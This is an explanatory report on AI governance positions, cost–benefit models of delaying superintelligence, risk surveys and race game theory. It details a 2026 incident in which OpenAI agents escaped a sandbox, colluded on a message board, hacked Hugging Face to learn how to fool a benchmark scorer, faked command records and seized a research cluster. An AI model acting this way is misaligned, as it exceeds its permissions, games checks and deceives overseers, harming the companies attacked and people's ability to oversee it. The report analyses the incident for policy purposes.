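# Governance positions on advanced AI, from banning superhuman systems to rejecting international coordination

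## The range of positions and how they differ

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current argument concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the companies that build it. Several of these companies aim to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Among people who take that prospect seriously, some want governments to ban superintelligence, while others want few new rules and no treaty.

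In this debate, alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, makes both problems harder because it leaves less time to notice a mistake. Many proposals would govern AI through compute, the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute by counting individual arithmetic operations, called FLOP.

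The argument reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with a government moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. It also asked for outside audits, new regulators and the tracking of large pools of compute. Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. No major lab paused, and Musk founded an AI company the same year.

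### Restriction at home, coordination abroad

Two questions separate the positions: how far a government should restrict AI at home, and how far it should coordinate with other states.

The strictest domestic option is prohibition, a legal ban on developing AI above some level of capability, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Pacing slows gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Under licensing, a developer needs government approval before training or releasing a model. A government can also require embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access similar to that of employees. Another issue in the United States is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can loosen or tighten the rules, depending on what replaces the state laws.

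International coordination means any joint action by states on AI, from a hotline to a treaty with inspections. The more a treaty restricts, the more it depends on verification, which is how each party checks that the others comply.

How much government control people want over AI at home doesn't determine whether they want international coordination. Supporters of a national AI project would give the US government a good deal of control over American labs in order to beat other countries. Someone else could want light rules at home and a treaty on a few extreme dangers.

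The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, is at the restrictive end. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls a global halt the only sufficient response, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a prohibition bill in Congress. The main pacing document is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, nearly 1,400 tech company employees signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. At the other end, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. President Trump took the same side in his 2026 speech to the United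 Nations.

| Position | At home | With other states | A holder | What the holder asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate prohibition | Ban above a capability limit | Global agreement with verification | MIRI | A global halt to frontier AI development |
| Pacing | Slower capability gains | Coordinated slowdown | Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" | US government planning for a coordinated slowdown |
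| Licensing | Approval before training or release | None needed | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023 framework) | An independent body that licenses developers of advanced models |
| Agreements short of a ban | Varies | Shared limits on particular dangers | Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) | International red lines by the end of 2026 |
| National advantage | State backing or direction of labs | Rivalry, perhaps with allies | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024) | A program on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence |
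| Light regulation | Rules on harmful uses, few on development | Little | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Regulation of how people use AI, not of how developers build it |
| Rejection of international coordination | Varies | None | Michael Kratsios | No global governance of AI by international bodies |

The commission in the fifth row defined artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed humans in all cognitive domains, which is close to the definition of superintelligence above.

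One person can hold several of these positions. Amodei has written essays in favor of pacing and has also argued for export controls that keep advanced chips from China, which is a national-advantage policy. MIRI wants a halt, but if that is politically impossible, it would start with what it calls an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development later. A government could build much of that under an agreement well short of a ban.

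### Two earlier classifications

In its paper, MIRI sorts the possibilities into four trajectories. In "Off Switch and Halt", states jointly build the ability to monitor and restrict AI, and then probably use it. In "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence and tries to control development worldwide. "Light-Touch" leaves most decisions to the companies, which MIRI considers close to the situation in April 2026. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries deter one another's advanced projects by threatening to sabotage them. MIRI grades each trajectory on four dangers (loss of control, misuse, war, and the lock-in of authoritarian rule or bad values) and finds only "Off Switch and Halt" acceptable.

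A second classification, from the AI safety research community, has three strategies. Cooperative development uses national and international regulation to favor trustworthy developers, whose systems then help defend against dangerous ones. In the strategic advantage approach, the United States or an allied bloc takes over or directs its labs and develops powerful AI first. A global moratorium slows or stops frontier work above some capability level.

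The choice among the three depends on how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI arrives. Cooperative development does best when there is plenty of time. Strategic advantage becomes more favorable when timelines are under about five years and alignment is fairly easy. A moratorium is the best option when transformative AI is extremely close, or when alignment is very hard and timelines are not long. The scheme also takes into account how easily a country can change course later. Moving from cooperation to a moratorium means tightening existing controls, whereas a country that has started a race will find it hard to regain its rivals' trust.

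MIRI's version has no separate category for licensing or pacing. It offers nothing between companies deciding for themselves and states building the means to stop them, though most actual legislation falls there. It also treats catastrophe as the default outcome of current methods, so its grades are of little help to a reader who thinks alignment is easier. The three-strategy version's main advantage is that it leaves that question open. But it omits both sabotage and a light-touch option. It also assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle and that good-faith engagement with China is possible, which many who reject coordination deny. Neither version separates the domestic question from the international one, so a senator who wants licensing but distrusts treaties fits in neither.

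### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) escaped a test environment at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Advocates of several positions now cite the episode. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the text in which the models reasoned before acting.

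According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal software store on 12 May. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation and offline, but by 26 May one had reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next step did not learn of its significance. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked out the store. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the agents' messages, and testing resumed.

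The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that normally block hacking. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The benchmark's creators estimated the share at 30 to 40 percent, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found traces of one another in the software store and set up a new message board. About 1,200 agents joined it over the following days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

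OpenAI (2026) at first told the public that the models had gone after test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check, and the agents gained nothing.

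The attack took about three days. An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and on 11 July others ran their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of the 533 that had already spent several hours on the board. Many wrote that the activity was unethical or outside their task but went ahead anyway, often to help their "peers". One coordinating agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and "recruiters" pressed agents running low on budget to sacrifice their own tasks in experiments for the group. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records of commands, all of them small trials as far as the investigators could tell. Some agents refused to take part. Platformer, citing METR's findings, reports that a few agents briefly considered alerting a human but none did.

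After Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, the agents turned back to OpenAI's network. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. By 19 July the agents had full administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert that day prompted OpenAI's inquiry. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week.

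The disclosed harm was small compared with the access the agents gained. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials as affected. The company found no tampering with public models or published software, though it was still checking partner and customer data at the time. OpenAI reported that agents also ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, copied some private test data into a public dataset, and used four accounts on four other services. It reported no effect on its own customers' data. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

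### What people dispute about it

Experts disagree over whether the agents went "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says they did not go rogue but cheated at a task OpenAI set them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, accepts the word if it means behavior far beyond what OpenAI intended and doesn't imply malicious goals. Both descriptions fit the transcripts. The disagreement matters for policy because a containment failure calls for better engineering, while a disposition to collude against instructions would persist in better-built environments. The evidence points to some of each. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents rose during a training run, and it concedes that its monitoring systems were not running on these tests.

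How much remains unknown is also disputed. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues and could redact non-public information, although they say that it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it misled them. Their investigation did not cover the agents' week inside OpenAI's network, from 13 to 19 July. Only OpenAI can settle whether the agents set up a lasting presence there. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Platformer quotes, argues that public evidence does not rule this out, though he doubts that it happened.

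The incident was one of several. Anthropic has said that its Claude model attacked three organizations during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. In September other researchers reported that OpenAI agents had left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said they believed that OpenAI had known about the messages and failed to disclose them, according to Malay Mail (2026). The European Commission did have an incident report from OpenAI by 7 September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Two days later Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached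 at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described further sites where agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had acted without permission.

People draw opposite policy conclusions from all this. Cotra, writing for herself, judged the incident more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and Anthropic's alignment lead, Ethan Perez, cited such problems as a reason for pacing. Some investors answer that talk of a slowdown serves the leading companies and threatens open-source development. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants openness and broad access to AI for defenders. His company's experience partly supports him. Commercial models refused to analyze the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, sees the incident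 as a failed test of the idea that friendly AI will protect people from rogue AI. The record is more mixed, since Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring did catch the intruders, though only after they had spent a weekend inside.

The lesson for licensing is narrower. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It exempts research, and lawyers question whether it covers internal testing, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

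### Chronology, March 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- 30 May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agree to cooperate on frontier AI risks.
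- 1 August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- 19 November 2024: The US-China commission recommends a Manhattan Project-style AI program.
- 11 February 2025: The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
- May 2025: MIRI publishes *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.
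- 22 September 2025: The Global Call for AI Red Lines appears.
- 22 October 2025: A new Future of Life Institute statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump orders a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- 12 May 2026: An OpenAI agent leaves the first known note on the improvised message board.
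- July 2026: Nearly 1,400 tech employees sign "Pacing the Frontier".
- 10–13 July 2026: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.
- 2 August 2026: The EU's AI Office gains powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.
- 26 August 2026: OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators publish their reports.
- 4 September 2026: Researchers reveal the DSEwiki incident.
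- October 2026: The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins.
- 4 December 2026: Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies.

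## How estimates of danger and of lost benefits determine how long to wait

Delaying AI is worth it if the catastrophe risk the delay removes outweighs the benefits it postpones. People who accept that rule can still disagree about whether to wait two months or forever, because they estimate the risk and the benefits differently.

### The inequality and a worked example

Suppose the aim is for as many people now living as possible to survive. Four quantities matter:

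- p₀ is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone if developers launch it today.
- p₁ is the same probability if they launch it a year from now.
- m is the share of living people who die in a year.
- f is the share of those deaths that a successful superintelligence would prevent.

To a close approximation, a year's delay saves lives when

p₀ − p₁ > f × m × (1 − p₁)

The left side is the risk that the year of waiting removes. The right side is the chance that a living person dies during the wait from something AI would have prevented. The factor (1 − p₁) is there because AI could prevent those deaths only if the launch went well.

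About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.7 percent. If AI would immediately end nearly all deaths, a year's delay must cut extinction risk by about 0.7 percentage points to break even. This assumes that the risk left after the delay is small. If it is still 50 percent, a cut of less than 0.4 points is enough.

| What AI would do | Whose lives count | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in risk needed |
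|---|---|---|---|
| End nearly all death | People now living | 60 million | 0.7 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | People now living | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| End nearly all death | People now living, plus 100 future people for each of them | 60 million | 0.007 points |

The second row may better describe the first years after a launch, since new treatments need trials, factories and clinics. In the third row, about a hundred times as many lives are lost if extinction occurs, while the number lost to a year's delay is the same as before, so cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 14,000 is enough to justify waiting a year.

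During a delay, people continue to suffer from illness and poverty as well as die, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could occur that superintelligence might have prevented. For someone who counts future generations, these other extinction risks are the main drawback of waiting, because extinction from any cause would destroy the whole future.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked through both ways of counting. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might conclude that speed matters above all else.

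Bostrom, by contrast, concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses a tiny fraction of what people could gain from them, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He added that the answer changes on a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight to people who exist or will exist anyway, but none to creating more people. People who hold that view have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

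In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the person-affecting view and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is launched safely. The 1,400 years is the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would fall to 33 percent, so the 97 percent figure depends mostly on the assumption about aging.

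That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year and looks for the best launch date. The online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, with no discounting of the future:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
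| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety work is very fast, a short wait is enough, and when it achieves nothing, waiting is usually pointless. The results are sensitive to how much people care about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 14.3-year wait becomes 75.8 years, and at 50 percent risk with no safety progress, the best choice changes from launching immediately to never launching.

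The short waits also result partly from a simplification. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the real rate of 0.7 percent. Most living people are young enough to have decades left, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. Using 0.7 percent in the same formula lengthens the 8.1-month wait in the table to more than 11 years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is still years long.

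Bostrom's preferred strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent for a year, then 5 percent. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent. Most of the case for a late, short pause depends on the early burst of progress, which is an assumption.

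Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later pauses, push the work into military programs or less cooperative states, or become a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances abruptly when the pause ends. Bostrom says that his timing results do not by themselves imply any policy.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* drew heavy criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that living people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he was working out one moral view among several and would not endorse it as the whole truth. Another commenter pointed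 out that the model has no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. That objection is harder to answer, because it adds a large possible loss from launching even for someone who cares only about people now living.

### Jones on growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), starts from income rather than lifespan. In its first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, or six times average yearly consumption. The risk from a year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 1 percent × 6, or 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent growth, so society should go ahead. At a 2 percent risk the loss is 12 percent, and society should stop at once.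 Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and at some point further growth no longer justifies the risk of extinction. When that point comes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, satisfaction can't rise above a fixed limit, so society stops after 4.5 years, when it is 57 percent richer and has accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

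In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time extinction risk at launch and can extend life. Without AI, growth is 2 percent and life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, 200-year lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
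| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but doubling lifespan justifies a risk of more than one in four, because the value of longer life is not capped as the value of consumption is. Jones's high cutoffs therefore come from medical benefits, as Bostrom's do.

Putting more weight on the future can lower or raise the cutoff in Jones's results. With infinite consumption, a γ of 2 and no gain in lifespan, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. With 200-year lives it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too. This need not contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because Jones compares using AI with never using it, whereas a delay leaves the benefits available later. Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year if that would bring the risk down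 to 27 percent. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and a 2025 correction to his code showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

### The argument for near-certain extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI put the initial risk close to 100 percent. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

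**Companies can build superintelligence with methods like today's.** Skeptics answer that the last steps may need new discoveries or slow physical experiments. These obstacles would at most delay superintelligence, and the objection has become less convincing as AI has surpassed people in one field after another.

**Nobody can specify or read a model's goals.** Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and engineers cannot look up the resulting aims. The best reply is that they do not need complete understanding, because partial tools for reading a model's internals, combined with tests of its behavior, might reveal dangerous aims in time. It is an open question whether these methods would still work on a model that recognizes when people are testing it.

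**Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the goals that emerge from training will differ from the intended ones.** They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. But unlike evolution, developers can inspect and retrain a model many times, and models learn a great deal about human values from human writing. The Hugging Face incident weakens the point about human values, since many of the agents went ahead with actions they themselves called unethical.

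**A superintelligence with different goals would take what people need to live, even if it did not hate them.** *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes both Bostrom and OpenAI's Sam Altman on the point that most goals are easier to reach with resources that humans now use. One answer is that a superintelligence would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, so even slight concern for people could be enough for it to do so. That makes extinction less likely, but people would still depend on a system they could not correct continuing to care about them.

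**Humanity would lose the conflict.** This premise may not hold, because a hostile system might face many other AI systems working for people, and it would need laboratories and factories to do much physical harm. But those other systems would protect people only if they were aligned, so this reply depends on the answer to the premise about goals.

Safety methods tested on weaker systems have to work the first time on one that could defeat humanity, because there is no second try. The critics' strongest objection is that if capability rises in steps, some failures will come early, at a scale people can survive, as the Hugging Face attack did. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system able to defeat humanity faces different choices from a weaker one, so the weaker system's good behavior is poor evidence of how the stronger one will behave.

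Someone who gave each of the six premises a 90 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would end up with a 53 percent chance that all six are true. The premises are related, so the right figure could be higher, and AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways. Still, near-certainty requires almost no doubt about any of the six, and measurement cannot yet settle most of them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) chose the argument to stress-test their method for judging whether decision-makers understand a risk. They note that when uncertainty is this high, theoretical arguments may have to take the place of direct measurements.

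The case for delay doesn't depend on disaster being nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares stand out for how slowly they expect the danger to fall. According to Bostrom, they favor eventually building superintelligence, presumably after a very long wait, and suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to manage the transition. MIRI's draft treaty would keep AI below superintelligence in the meantime.

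Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of an AI disaster is not fixed. It depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, but wants to slow development enough for people to make those choices well.

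In terms of the inequality, Amodei argues that p₁ depends on what developers do with the year. He is surely right, and this is compatible with a high risk under present practices. His further belief that good practice can make the risk very small is much less certain. He runs a company that depends on that belief being true, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that he has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

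### What researchers estimate

The most widely cited figures come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI venues. One version of the question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

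Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models in November 2026. Their answers varied much less, but he does not treat them as independent judgments because they probably reflect published surveys and how developers trained the models. A third group, the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, answered a slightly altered version of the question (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

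| Respondents | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 0–70% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | 10% | 10.2% | 3.5–15.8% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | In the 40–60% range | 50.5% | Not reported |

The Harvard listeners chose to attend, which probably explains much of the gap. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome when asked to assume that AI outperforms humans at all tasks.

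More recent evidence suggests growing concern but includes fewer numerical estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development, a policy view that people with very different estimates of risk can hold. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gives at least 10 percent, The Jerusalem Post reports. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

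All of these numbers are weak evidence about the true risk. There are no past superintelligence launches to learn from, and being good at building AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Individual estimates collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to below 0.01 percent (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun), but the forecasters did not all define catastrophe the same way. Many forecasts also assume some response from governments and companies. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the danger is small or that the forecaster expects people to deal with it in time, and these have opposite implications for policy.

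Using the mean estimate of danger instead of the median can by itself change the answer. If AI would end nearly all death, a year's delay must remove about 14 percent of the danger to be worth it at the survey's median of 5 percent, but only 4 percent of the danger at the mean of 16.2 percent. The inequality also depends on how much the risk would fall if developers waited, which none of these surveys asked about.

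### What has to happen during a delay

Delaying the launch of advanced AI helps when researchers use the time to find and fix dangerous behavior, build better tests, or work out how to contain systems that fail them. It helps less if rivals don't pause. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, if safety work makes no progress, waiting is worthwhile only when the initial risk is about as high as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and then the best choice is never to launch. At lower risks, waiting is not worthwhile because people die in the meantime and the launch is as dangerous as before.

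Some safety gains look quick. For example, switching on the monitoring that was missing from OpenAI's hacking tests takes only weeks. Fixes like that favor at least a short delay, even for someone who thinks the overall risk is modest. A delay of many years makes sense only if alignment research will keep making progress after the easy problems are solved.

The benefits lost by waiting also depend on what the rules restrict. If a limit on frontier models leaves medical AI free to develop, patients lose only the treatments that would have needed something more powerful, which makes f smaller in the inequality. More benefits are lost under broad limits, which is why Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, wants any agreement to include a way of deciding when safety has improved enough to relax them.

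## Rivalry between states: when racing, restraint or sabotage looks rational

A country that slows down may gain little if a rival keeps going. In American debates the rival is nearly always China, and the usual objection to a slowdown is "if we stop, China will not". Whether this is a good reason to race depends on what each country expects from each possible outcome.

### The race as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose to stop or to race without knowing what the other will do. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

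| Choice | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 8 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 2 |

If the rival stops with probability q, stopping is worth 8q on average and racing is worth 6q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 4q. Stopping is therefore better when q is above one half. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Each country would rather stop if the other does, so the obstacle to stopping is a lack of trust.

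If the score for racing alone rises from 6 to 10, racing is worth 2 + 8q, which is always 2 more than stopping. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2, although both would get 8 if they stopped. Trust is no longer enough, because even a country certain that its rival will stop does better by racing. An agreement would have to change the scores. Inspections could do this if they sometimes caught a cheater early enough for the other country to start racing too, which would leave both with 2. If inspectors catch cheating that early more than a quarter of the time, cheating on a rival that has stopped is worth less than 8, and honoring the agreement is the better choice.

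The scores depend on what a country expects to gain by winning and how dangerous it thinks the race is. Someone who expects the winner to gain permanent military dominance will give a high score to racing while the rival holds back. The score is lower if a lead would be brief or hard to turn into power. A high risk of losing control of the AI lowers the score of all three outcomes in which anybody races, even the one in which only the rival does. Yudkowsky and Soares would score all three near zero, in which case a country loses almost nothing by stopping, whatever China does.

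The two governments may also think they are playing different games. If China thinks it is in a stag hunt but believes the United States sees a prisoner's dilemma, China will expect the Americans to race and will race as well. One government's pessimism can therefore be enough to start a race the other did not want.

### How competition affects safety

Developers also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

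A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that slightly reduces its safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the reduction divided by µ. The reduction also adds risk in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1 in n. The two effects balance when safety equals µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by being careless.

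With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

The second finding is that information about skill makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. With two teams, and µ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent when all skills are public and 78 percent when teams know only their own. Adding teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because a weak,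 reckless team is unlikely to beat four others.

The finding concerns information about how capable the rivals are. It does not count against inspections, which can show each side that the other is taking precautions. In the model, teams cannot make agreements or punish anyone for breaking them.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which would be difficult today. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Even if the two governments reached an agreement, each would still have to restrain companies that compete with one another.

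### How much delay a lead can buy

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. If its lead is L months and it slows to a fraction s of full speed while the rival continues at full speed, the rival catches up after L/(1 − s) months. A lead of 8 months lasts 16 months at half speed.

| Lead | Time until the rival catches up at 75% speed | At 50% speed | At a full stop | Total delay gained |
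|---|---|---|---|---|
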